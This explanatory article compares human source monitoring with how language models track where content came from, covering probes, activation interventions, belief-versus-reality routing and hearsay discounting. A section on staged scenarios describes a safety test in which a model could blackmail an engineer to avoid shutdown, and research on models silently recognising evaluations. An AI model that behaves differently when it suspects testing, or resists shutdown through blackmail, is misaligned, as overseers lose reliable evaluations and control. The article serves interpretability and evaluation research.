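# Do Language Models Keep Track of Where Their Knowledge Came From?

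## Source monitoring in people and what it would mean for a model

Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for the processes by which people attribute a memory to its origin, such as a newspaper, a friend, a film, a dream or a thought of their own. It usually works without effort, but it sometimes fails, as when someone repeats something from a novel as news. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text that include encyclopedia entries, fiction, court records, advertisements and gossip, and they read more text when people use them. Researchers have begun to ask whether anything inside a model marks where its content came from, and whether such a mark affects what the model writes.

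Provenance means where a piece of content came from: its author, document, genre, time of learning, and the channel through which it arrived. Research on people suggests that provenance is not simply a label that content either has or lacks. That research also supplies several of the experimental designs needed to test a model fairly.

### Memories without labels

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a model of reality monitoring, the part of source monitoring that separates what a person perceived from what they imagined or thought up. On their account, people usually infer a memory's source afterwards from what the memory is like, rather than recording the source when they form the memory. *Memory confusions for real and imagined completions of symmetrical visual patterns* (Finke, Johnson and Shyi, 1988) lists the relevant features: sensory detail, time and place,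 detail of meaning, and traces of the mental operations that produced the memory. For example, someone who saw a film last week remembers scenes and a cinema, while someone who only thought about going remembers less of that and more of the thinking. These differences hold only on average, so people can misjudge a memory's source, most often when the two kinds of memory have similar features.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, turned this into a general framework that also covers eyewitness testimony, cryptomnesia (mistaking someone else's idea for one's own) and how people come to believe things from fiction. The same logic applies to any pair of sources. In an example from *Monitoring what is real*, a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it came from the radio and not from television.

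Johnson, Foley and Leach (1988), in *The consequences for memory of imagining in another person's voice*, tested the idea with 24 students and 60 common nouns. They kept thirty of the nouns back to use as new words in the memory test. Of the other thirty, an assistant spoke some aloud ("Kathy, say bird") and the student silently imagined the rest. One group imagined the words in their own voice, another in the voice of the assistant who was speaking, and the third in the voice of a different assistant, whom they had heard read a sample paragraph. After about three minutes of chat, the students took a surprise test in which they classified each word as heard, imagined or new.

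All the groups recognised about 80% of the old words, but they differed in how accurately they remembered where the words had come from. Students who had imagined in their own voice got the origin right for 89% of the words they recognised, compared with 78% for those who had imagined a third person's voice and 62% for those who had imagined the speaker's voice. Guessing would give about 50%. The errors were mostly imagined words that students called "heard". In the speaker's-voice group, students called 44% of the imagined words "heard" and only 34% "imagined", while they seldom took a heard word for an imagined one.

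Johnson, Foley and Leach read this as evidence against tags. If the mind tagged each memory as "from outside" or "from inside", and errors came from losing the tag, the choice of voice should make no difference, but it made a large one. The groups had only seven to nine people each, and the gap between one's own voice and a third person's was not significant by the usual threshold. A second experiment, with 15 women and a tape-recorded speaker, gave the same main result, .75 for words imagined in one's own voice against .64 for the speaker's. A defender of tags could still reply that people use features only when a tag is missing. That would fit the numbers, but the defender would have to grant that people rely on features in just those cases where they go wrong.

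People judge where a memory came from by traces of mental effort as well as by sensory detail. Finke and colleagues showed 96 students a mixture of whole shapes and half shapes, and asked some of them to imagine the halves completed. Later the students had to say which shapes they had seen whole. Imagining hurt performance only for shapes with left-right symmetry, which an earlier group had rated easier to complete. Students apparently remembered the effort of completing the harder shapes, which helped them recognize that they had imagined the whole. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that easy completions may also have produced better images. Effortless inferences are easy to mistake for something heard or read for the same reason. Someone who listens to a story in which a spy tosses secret papers into a fireplace may later be sure that the story mentioned the papers burning, when the listener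 only inferred it.

According to *The effect of disagreement on children's source memory performance*, people do take a speaker's reliability into account when deciding what to believe, but they seem to store most of the resulting beliefs without recording where they came from, and to reconstruct a source later if someone asks. This distinction will matter for models. It can also be unclear which source is correct. A viewer who expects rain after the weather report saw a map, heard a presenter and drew an inference, and any of these could count as the source.

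### Content that outlasts its source

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède described a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder associated with alcoholism. A few minutes after he read her a story, she could sometimes give details of it, but she denied that anyone had read to her and thought the details were just an idea that had crossed her mind. In *Retrieval without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) studied this problem, called source amnesia, under controlled conditions and distinguished it from ordinary source forgetting. A person with source forgetting knows that someone in the experiment supplied the fact but names the wrong person, while a person with source amnesia remembers the fact but attributes it to a guess, a newspaper or the radio.

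Schacter and his colleagues tested whether eight patients with severe memory disorders could remember where they had learned a fact. They invented the facts so that nobody could have learned them elsewhere. For example, one of two experimenters asked what job Bob Hope's father had, then told the patient he was a fireman. The question was repeated after one or four others, and the patient had to answer it and say how they knew the answer. The test also included easy questions, such as what Al Capone did, which patients could plausibly say they had learned about at school or from newspapers. When the patients recalled an invented fact correctly, they failed nearly 40% of the time to remember that either experimenter had told them. Healthy people whose recall had fallen to the same level rarely made that error, though they often forgot which experimenter had told them.

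The sleeper effect concerns trust in a source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four then-disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some booklets attributed an article to a trusted source (for the submarine, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer), while others attributed the same article to a distrusted one (*Pravda*). Each topic had a version for and a version against, and both versions appeared under both kinds of source, so differences in the text could not explain differences in its effect.

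Right after reading, the net share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones, although the students had learned the facts equally well from both. Hovland and Weiss described a reader of *Pravda* as thinking, "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Four weeks later, the net share had fallen by 10.7 points for trusted sources and risen by 7.4 points for distrusted ones, to about 12% and 14%, so the students were no longer discounting the distrusted sources.

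Many of the students still remembered who had written what. After four weeks, 55% of those who had originally disagreed with a distrusted source could still name it, as could 77% of those who had agreed. Hovland and Weiss therefore concluded that people need not forget a source for it to stop affecting their opinions. It is enough that the source no longer comes to mind with the content. Unlike Claparède's patient, who had the content but could not name its source, many of the Yale students could name the source even though their opinions no longer reflected it.

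The sleeper effect is less dependable than its fame suggests. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 sets of data and found that agreement with discounted messages rose over time by only 0.08 standard deviations, exactly as much as in people who had read no message. On average the effect is only relative, in that agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21 standard deviations while agreement with discounted messages did not fall. Agreement with discounted messages rose more, by 0.25 standard deviations, when readers were able and motivated to think about the message and learned of the bad source only after reading it. Presumably these readers had already taken in the arguments, and they remembered the warning separately and for less time.

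### How a language model learns

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and puts out a probability for every token that might come next. In the main phase of training, a procedure feeds it documents and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a document of tokens x₁, x₂, … the procedure lowers the quantity

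L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to each actual next token. After each adjustment the text is gone. What remains is a slight change in the weights, and the next batch of documents changes the same weights again. Developers afterwards train the model further to behave as an assistant, but most of its factual knowledge dates from this first phase.

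The content of a model's answer can therefore come from two sources. One is the context, the text available to the model while it answers, which includes the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. The other is knowledge stored in the model's weights, which it can state even when the text it learned from is not in the context. Tracking where content came from is a different problem in each case.

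For text in view, prediction gives a strong reason to recognise what kind of text it is. The words "She opened the door and saw" continue one way in a ghost story, another way in a police statement and a third way in an estate agent's brochure. If k stands for the kind of text, the ideal prediction is a weighted average over kinds:

p(next | text so far) = Σₖ p(k | text so far) · p(next | k, text so far).

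Any model that predicts well over a mixed collection has to behave roughly as though it computed this sum, even if it does not do so in separate steps. It must therefore infer k from vocabulary, layout and tone, since most documents do not state their genre. Johnson and Raye argued that people similarly infer the source of a memory from its features, without a label. It would be surprising if models did not make this kind of inference.

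The reasoning does not apply to stored knowledge. Suppose a forum post in the training data gives the year a lighthouse closed. Storing the year helps the model predict later pages that mention the lighthouse, but storing where the year came from helps only if later text depends on the source, as footnotes, book reviews and arguments about an encyclopedia's errors do. Such text is abundant for famous works but may not exist for an obscure claim. A model can state that Arthur Conan Doyle created Sherlock Holmes because this appears in thousands of documents. But this is another fact about the world, learned in the same way as the others, and not a record of where the model encountered Holmes.

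A middle possibility is that training ties a fact from a novel to the context it appeared in, so that the model produces it readily in passages that resemble the novel and hardly ever elsewhere. The model's use of the fact would then depend on where it came from, even though the model stored nothing that looks like a source. The training objective neither requires this nor rules it out, and only experiments can show how far it happens.

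### Probes and interventions

Psychologists have to infer what a person's memory contains from what the person says about it, but researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal computations directly. For each token it processes, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer. Each list can be treated as a point in a space that often has several thousand dimensions.

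A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a text is fiction, from a model's activations h. It computes w·h + b and predicts "fiction" if the result is positive and "not fiction" if it is negative. The researcher fits w and b on labelled examples, then tests the probe on examples it has not seen. Researchers keep the probe simple because a more complex classifier might infer the genre from traces of the words in the activations, whereas a linear probe can succeed only if the activations already encode the genre in a simple form.

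A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it. Testing that requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can add a multiple of a chosen direction v to an activation h, giving h + αv, or copy activations recorded on one text into the model's processing of another. If v marks fiction and the model relies on it, adding αv while the model reads an encyclopedia entry should make it treat the entry as a story, but adding a random vector of the same size should not. The random vector is a necessary control because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the model may hold the same information in several places and the experiment may have changed only one.

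### Decodable, used, reportable

Human subjects can remember a source and disregard it, or rely on content whose source they cannot name. The question "Does the model know where this came from?" is therefore too loose, because it combines standards that a model can meet or fail separately.

Suppose the sentence "The lighthouse at Tarrow Head went dark in 1907" appears word for word in a novel, a forum post and an encyclopedia. The place is invented so that a model could not have learned the fact from any other source. Schacter and his colleagues invented a job for Bob Hope's father for the same reason.

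The source is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the activations. In the easy version, the model has the novel, the post or the entry in its context, and the researcher fits the probe on activations at the last word of the sentence, which is worded identically in all three documents. In the hard version, the sentence was in the model's training data, and the researcher asks about the lighthouse with no document in context. This requires many such claims, each assigned at random to one kind of document, instead of a single claim that appears in all three, so that the researcher can fit the probe on some claims and test it on others.

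The source is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. Asked when the lighthouse went dark, a model that uses provenance might state the year without qualification if it read the encyclopedia, add that the year rests on an anonymous post if it read the forum, and say that this happens in a story if it read the novel. Intervention gives stronger evidence. If researchers shift the activations from "novel" towards "encyclopedia" and the model stops mentioning a story, the mark was influencing its answer.

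*Reportable* means that the model can state the source correctly when someone asks. A model that answers "an encyclopedia" just because the sentence sounds like one is guessing, not reporting the source, even if the answer is right. People often guess this way too. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of readers who decide that they must have seen a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Psychologists use mathematical models to separate real source memory from such guessing. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)g, where D is the chance of truly remembering the source and g is the chance of guessing it correctly without remembering it. If claims are assigned evenly and at random to three sources, g is one third, so a model that names the right source half the time has a D of one quarter.

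A model could pass any of these tests and fail another. A probe might find the source in activations that don't affect the answer. The model might hedge on forum claims but be unable to say why when asked. Or it might correctly name the novel as its source but still give 1907 as historical fact when asked a plain question about the lighthouse, much as the Yale students could still name *Pravda* after they had stopped discounting it.

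### What a probe may be reading instead

A probe trained to distinguish encyclopedia sentences from sentences in novels will use anything that differs between the two sets, not only provenance.

Truth can also be mistaken for source. Most encyclopedia sentences are true and many sentences in novels are not, and activations are known to separate true from false statements to some degree. But novels also contain many true sentences about London, and encyclopedias contain mistakes. *Memory of Fictional Information* makes the same criticism of studies of human readers, in which researchers have often treated the source of information as a proxy for whether it is fictional. A children's book can teach real biology through a talking animal. People also know that unicorns are fictional without connecting them to any particular book, so marking something as fictional doesn't require recording where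 it came from.

Plausibility also confounds the test. A sentence about a dragon suggests a novel, whatever document it came from. A probe that picks up on dragons will score well, but it will have detected only which claims are likely in which genre. The newspaper readers used the same shortcut.

Familiarity is perhaps the hardest confound to remove. Encyclopedic facts tend to recur across thousands of documents, while a detail from a minor novel may occur once, so it is hard to separate whether a fact is encyclopedic from how often it is repeated. People confuse source and familiarity too. They rate statements they have met before as truer, which is called the illusory truth effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* sets out one explanation, that people forget where they met a statement and take the remaining familiarity as a sign of credibility. This explanation predicts that the effect gets stronger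 as memory for the source fades, but the rival explanations in the same paper predict that it gets weaker, so the question is contested even for people.

Researchers can design experiments to break each of these correlations. They can put true sentences into fiction and false ones into reference works, or keep the wording constant while the source changes, as Hovland and Weiss did with their articles. They can also match claims for how often the model has been exposed to them or for the probability it assigns them. If an experiment does none of this, a high probe score is weak evidence that the model keeps track of provenance.

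### Where the comparison with people breaks down

In the human theory, reality monitoring is possible because memories of what people saw or heard tend to carry more sensory detail than memories of what they imagined. A text-only model has no such contrast. A user's message, a retrieved web page and the model's own earlier sentences all reach it as tokens of the same kind, so it can distinguish them only by position, formatting, style or the special markers between speakers' turns.

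A model has an advantage over human subjects because the text in its context stays available word for word instead of fading into a gist. It can therefore appear to have excellent source memory while using hardly any. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified the words they had generated with perfect accuracy because those words were still in their context.

For stored knowledge, by contrast, a model has less to go on than a person does. Johnson's framework assumes that a person can recall part of the original event and examine it. Training leaves a model no separate record of its exposure to a document, only small changes spread over weights that it also uses for everything else it has learned. For a common fact, those changes come from thousands of documents. The ordinary general knowledge of healthy adults is a closer comparison than source amnesia, which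 is the loss of a healthy person's ability to recollect the event. Few people remember learning what Al Capone did. When asked how they know, they say "school" or "the newspapers", and they are probably right, but they are inferring this from what schools teach and newspapers print.

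## Actual, pictured, believed and staged content

A text can describe the same flower as red in the garden, purple in a portrait and yellow in the opinion of a visitor who has never seen it. Readers do not treat these as contradictions, because each colour holds only in its own context. To answer questions about the text, a model has to connect each colour with the right context.

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called these contexts mental spaces. In his theory, phrases such as "in the portrait", "Alice believes", "yesterday" and "if things were different" all open a partial description in which a familiar object can have new properties while remaining the same object. Formal semantics, the logical study of meaning, treats these phrases separately because different inferences hold after each. Tense, for example, shifts the time at which a sentence has to be true. In a belief report, we can't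 always swap two descriptions of the same person, as we can in ordinary sentences. If Alice believes that the author of a letter is a fool, and her brother wrote the letter, it doesn't follow that she believes her brother is a fool.

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked which of these views better describes the inside of a language model and concluded that it is mostly Fauconnier's.

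### A slot for the value and a router for the context

Steele and colleagues propose a mechanism with two parts. When the model reads that the cup in the painting is green, a small set of directions in its activations at the word "green", called the value slot, holds the colour. The value slot has the same format whichever context the colour belongs to. When the text later returns to the cup, a few directions in the activations at that point, called the router, determine which context's colour the model retrieves. Both parts are directions that researchers identify by changing them and observing the effect, not separate components of the network.

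The test texts were simple: "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green," followed by a neutral clause ending in "cup". With four possible colours, guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Besides paintings, the alternative contexts included dreams, films, beliefs, the past, hypotheticals and reported speech. Steele and colleagues ran the main experiments on three small open models from unrelated families (Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B).

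At the final "cup", linear probes on Qwen's activations identified the real colour in 96% of cases and the painted colour in 94%. The clauses came in random order, so the probes could not have reached this accuracy from the order of the colours alone. For properties other than colour, such as hair or wealth, a direction that separated "in reality" from "in the movie" for some properties also separated them for others in 83% of cases on Qwen and 89% on Pythia.

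To find out whether the models use this information, the researchers copied part of the activation at "cup" from one text, the donor, into the model's processing of another:

h′ = h + RRᵀ(h_donor − h).

Here h is the original activation and the columns of R are a few perpendicular directions. Only the component along those directions changes. A method called Distributed Alignment Search keeps the model fixed and adjusts R until the swap makes the model answer with the painting's colour. On new texts, swapping along one direction in Qwen switched the answer in 88% of cases, two directions in 97% and four in 100%. A random direction switched it in 58%, because the donor text also contained the painted colour and some of that information carried over. The difference between the average "painting" and average "reality" activations did no better than a random direction.

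That last result calls for caution because the effect appears only after a search that optimises for it. Such a search might find directions that can force an answer but that the model does not normally use, or directions that merely copy a colour from one text to the other. To test for copying, Steele and colleagues used donor texts in which the painting had a different colour than in the target text. The models then switched to the painting's colour in the target text, and the donor's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. So the swap mostly changed which context the model used.

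To test whether different contexts share a router, the researchers trained eight directions on one kind of context and applied them unchanged to the others. They scored the result as

transfer index = (f_other − f_random) / (f_same − f_random),

where f is the share of answers that switch: f_same for the kind of context used in training, f_other for the rest and f_random for random directions. They decided in advance that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism.

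| Model | Switches, same kind of context | Switches, other kinds | Transfer index (range over three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 (0.67–0.78) |
| Pythia-2.8b | 100% | 92% | 0.89 (0.88–0.89) |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 (0.66–0.74) |

Qwen and Falcon3 only just reached the threshold, and both had runs below it. Directions trained on paintings transferred least well. But random directions switched only about a third of answers, so these contexts seem to share much of the same mechanism.

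If models used the same directions for paintings, beliefs and yesterday, those directions might record only that a value is not the actual, current one, which would make them less useful for tracking provenance. However, the models do keep some finer distinctions. Probes trained on one kind of context transferred with 89–92% accuracy to related kinds, such as from a film to a dream, but with only 53–76% accuracy to unrelated ones. Steele and colleagues leave open whether a painting and a belief in the same text would have separate routers. Nested contexts apparently do, since in larger models "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" shared a value slot with her present belief but had a separate router. Possibility was the exception, as models told what Alice believes and what she *might* believe often gave the first colour for both.

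### Reporting a value and reasoning from it

In another experiment, the text contained a single colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. The model could either name the colour or say who gets the object. In Qwen, directions trained to change the named colour did so every time and never changed the recipient. Directions trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, but changed the named colour in only 32% of cases. The colour the model named and the recipient it inferred could therefore each change without the other, although both depended on the same word in the text.

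The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where changing the named colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. This may be partly because the researchers intervened at layer 13 of 22 in Falcon3, but at layer 34 of 36 in Qwen, where little computation remains. Pythia could not apply the rule at all, so the evidence comes from one rule and two small models, with a single training run for Qwen. If the result generalises, correcting a model's statements about a piece of content will not necessarily correct its inferences from that content.

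### Beliefs that differ from the facts

A false belief is a harder case than a painting because the believer and the narrator disagree about the same object. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They had the models complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable at attributing beliefs, so the interventions used Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The versions without chat training also needed a few worked examples.

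Belief and reality used the same value slot but different routers. Directions trained to control the answer about Anna's belief controlled the answer about the real cup with 87–95% of their usual effect. To test the router, the researchers took activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and copied a few directions into the end of "The cup is". The models normally complete this with the real colour, but now they always gave the colour Anna believed it was, and never the colour from the other text. A separate router for reality had the opposite effect on questions about Anna, and neither router had more than 28% of the other's effect.

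Removing a router is a better test of whether the model relies on it, because nothing from another text enters the computation. When Steele and colleagues removed the belief router from OLMo-2, the model's accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero. Removing the reality router cut accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. One control failed: copying belief activations into a question that was already about belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some of Qwen's answers. The copied activations therefore contain more than a choice of context.

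So the same design handles false beliefs, except that belief and reality have separate routers. An accurate probe doesn't necessarily show where the model selects between the two. In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word could tell belief from reality with 100% accuracy, but the directions that control the answer at that word work alike for both, so the selection happens elsewhere.

Sometimes a model has to infer a belief from what a character saw. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but does not see Ben paint it red, she should think it is blue. Changing which painter Carol sees changed Qwen's answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about what the believer saw made no difference in Qwen and changed 5% of answers in Mistral. Stated and inferred beliefs mostly share a slot, but inference may leave a trace. In Qwen2.5-14B, directions trained on inferred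 beliefs worked better on inferred colours in paintings than on stated ones, and gave almost complete control over the inferred colours. Directions trained on stated values had no such advantage on stated colours. This resembles how Finke's students used remembered mental effort to recognise what they had imagined, though the result so far comes from one model.

### Where a statement holds and where it came from

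The same narrator supplies both "in reality the cup is blue" and "in the painting the cup is green", so the model is tracking where a statement holds rather than who made it. These can differ, as when an encyclopedia summarizes the plot of a novel. The summary is true only in the story, but its source is the encyclopedia. Full provenance covers both where a statement holds and who made it. A mental space supplies where it holds, and adds who made it only in contexts such as reported speech.

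The texts also make the task easy, because each one names the context right next to the value. Steele and colleagues conclude from probes that the model rereads this binding from the text when a question calls for it. When a text described two objects, probes at the first object's name read its own colours only 7 to 9 percentage points better than the other object's, and that advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. Rereading works well for text in view, where large commercial models kept real and painted colours apart for eight objects at once. It would not work for stored knowledge, because there is no text to reread.

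Models do not always separate contexts this clearly in longer, more natural texts. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Google's Gemma 3. They then had the model process role-play conversations, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. On questions related to the role-play, the probe's readings reversed, so that it scored false answers as factual and true answers as non-factual. Readings for basic science questions hardly changed. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Role-play that is not labelled as fiction can therefore shift a model's representation of what is factual, and an explicit label seems to limit that shift.

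### Scenarios that look staged

Sometimes a whole situation is staged but not labeled as staged. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, its model Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail him. A model has to infer from the plot that Kyle is invented.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for unspoken suspicion of this kind in Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that begin as copies of the model under study. The first turns a single activation h into a paragraph of English. The second receives only that paragraph and reconstructs the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², on the reasoning that a paragraph must contain much of the activation's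 information if the second model can rebuild the activation from it. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail Kyle and did not mention a test, but the English produced from its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, the researchers translated activations at 50 random points in each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any translation referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, where Claude never voiced suspicion, 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. Of the 16 evaluations in the paper, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those Claude never said that it might be in a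 test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can check these figures against what Claude actually suspected, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they changed as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they took a direction derived from prompts that tell the model it is being tested. Adding this direction made references to tests more common in the translations, and subtracting it made them rarer. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. The rates fell or stayed the same, though several differences were within the noise. These results make it unlikely that the references to tests are pure invention. But the rewriting turned exam questions into chatty messages, so it changed the format as well as the realism. Also, a single reference among 50 translations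 was enough to count, so a 26% rate does not mean that Claude was 26% sure it was being tested.

The translations invent a great deal. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked claims about the source text from four publicly released versions built for open models. In every version, the text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. For a sentence giving the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart, one translation correctly mentioned a real name but gave several false ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training goal permits this, because a description can be good enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found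 that one released version's own reconstructor was better at matching translations to activations than at detecting a single false claim. It ranked the right translation above translations of unrelated activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the right translation by only one false claim, it ranked the right one higher just 60% of the time, on 35 items, where guessing would give 50%.

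These studies test claims about the text, which are easier to check than claims about what a model suspects. Claims about suspicions could be more or less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and "this is a test" is a broad theme. Some evidence also suggests that translations can bring out information a model fails to report. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B for the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. Under almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from translations of its activations than from the text itself. So some facts about a text's origin can be decoded from a small model's activations even though the model reports them poorly.

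Simpler methods also find a difference between tests and ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built linear probes for six open models. At its best layer, each probe scored a random test prompt above a random ordinary prompt more than 70% of the time. At least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of suspicion about being tested, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses did. However, in the models that the researchers steered, pushing activations in the "test" direction made such signs more likely, so the direction can influence a model's responses even when it normally doesn't.

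Such probes may detect only that a prompt looks like a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B in the usual way, to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages. When she had the users' messages rewritten as benchmark-style questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A probe trained on examples in which format and purpose varied independently made that mistake only 7.2% of the time, though it may have relied on other differences between the datasets. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that wording matters too, since directions built from different phrasings of "you are being tested" agree far less than directions built from the same phrasing.

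The same doubt applies to the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, where some translations mentioned the benchmark by name. Recognising a familiar set of problems is a form of source recognition, but it differs from suspecting that a situation is staged. Exam format is a less likely explanation for the blackmail scenario, which is a story about an engineer. But there the translations revealed suspicion in fewer transcripts than Claude's own words did, apparently because translations taken at 50 random points can easily miss a brief remark in a long response. Even translations taken right next to such a remark did not mention a test. The clearest evidence of suspicion in this scenario, the one that most resembles a staged scene, was what Claude wrote openly.

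## Hearsay and named sources

The sentence "the neighbour says the water will be off tomorrow" reports a claim and identifies who made it. Listeners decide how much to believe the claim based on what they know about that person, and most would trust a notice from the water company more. A model could keep the neighbour's claim apart from the facts, as models do with paintings and beliefs, and still treat whatever the neighbour says as settled. To find out whether a model gives reported content less weight, researchers have to measure how much the report changes what the model rates as likely.

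### The same sentence as knowledge and as hearsay

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used a dataset of everyday inferences in which each item pairs a photograph's caption with a hypothesis about the scene. Each pair comes with a strengthener, a sentence that makes the hypothesis more likely, and a weakener, a sentence that makes it less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but a water-splashing festival nearby would weaken that conclusion.

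The model first estimated the probability of the hypothesis from the caption alone. In separate calls, it estimated the probability again with one of the two sentences added. The added sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

Jhang's main measure, directional movement, is the average distance that the two sentences move the estimate in the right direction. If p₀ is the first estimate and p_S and p_W are the estimates after the strengthener and the weakener, then

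s = ½[(p_S − p₀) + (p₀ − p_W)] = ½(p_S − p_W).

Suppose a model's estimate is 60% at first, 80% after the strengthener alone and 30% after the weakener alone. It has moved 20 and 30 points in the right directions, so s, the average movement, is 25 points. If the same two sentences are worded as hearsay and the estimates are 75% and 40%, s is 17.5, which is 7.5 points lower.

Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings, from small open models to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two small models saw all 240 pairs and the other configurations saw 120. When the sentence was presented as something learned, the estimates moved in the right direction in every configuration, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. Hearsay moved the estimates 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15, a reduction of between about a tenth and just over a third. In the other two, gpt-oss-120b and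 Qwen3.5-4B, the difference was too small to tell from zero. Jhang had decided in advance that differences below 5 points would be of little interest, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the largest difference, was clearly above that threshold.

Hearsay also made more estimates move the wrong way. The share rose in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports it, for example from 16.3% to 22.1% in OLMo-2 and from 7.9% to 12.5% in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one item about two college football players, the weakener was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when this was presented as something it had "learned", but raised it to 100% when it was presented as something someone had said. Jhang thinks the model dismissed the report as incompatible with the scene. In ordinary conversation, "someone said" can also hint that the speaker doubts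 the claim, and a model that has picked up this usage might treat the report as evidence against the claim.

Part of the increase may come from noise in the models' answers. When Jhang put the same question twice to three of the models, the two answers differed by 2 to 10 points on average. If hearsay only makes estimates move less, more of them end up near their starting point, where noise of that size can push them to the wrong side. But a uniform discount doesn't explain all the results either, because it should affect both strengtheners and weakeners. In OLMo-2, hearsay cut the effect of strengtheners from 14.4 to 4.7 points and left the effect of weakeners unchanged, while in GPT-6.1 Sol it mainly reduced the effect of weakeners, from 24.7 to 16.5 points. Jhang noticed these patterns only afterwards and did not test them separately.

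None of this shows whether the models discount hearsay too little or too much. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the estimate, and nobody has collected human estimates under the same two wordings. The right discount also depends on who "someone" is and how likely that person would be to say the same thing if it were false, which the prompt doesn't specify. There is also no neutral wording to compare against, because "something else you learned" implies that the sentence is true, while the other wording presents it as an anonymous report.

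Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, gave 16 open models false claims such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 framings. Each claim contradicted a fact the model knew, and they counted the model as persuaded if it then affirmed the false claim and denied the true one. Claims that began "According to the World Factbook" persuaded the models more than the average framing, and claims that began "My brother believes" persuaded them less. "I've heard that" did not differ reliably from the average. Source quality explains only part of these results, since commands and the tone people use with small children were also unusually persuasive. The models also need not have judged the brother unreliable, because a model that distinguishes beliefs from reality can accept that he believes a claim and still treat the claim as false.

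### Languages that mark the source in the verb

English speakers can leave out how they know something, but in some languages the form of the verb indicates whether the speaker saw an event, inferred it or heard about it. Linguists call this evidentiality. Turkish has two common past endings, written -DI and -mIş. "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" means that Ahmet saw Ali and suggests that the speaker witnessed it, while "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw him. Linguists disagree about whether -DI marks direct evidence or is just a past tense that makes the speaker sound more committed to the claim.

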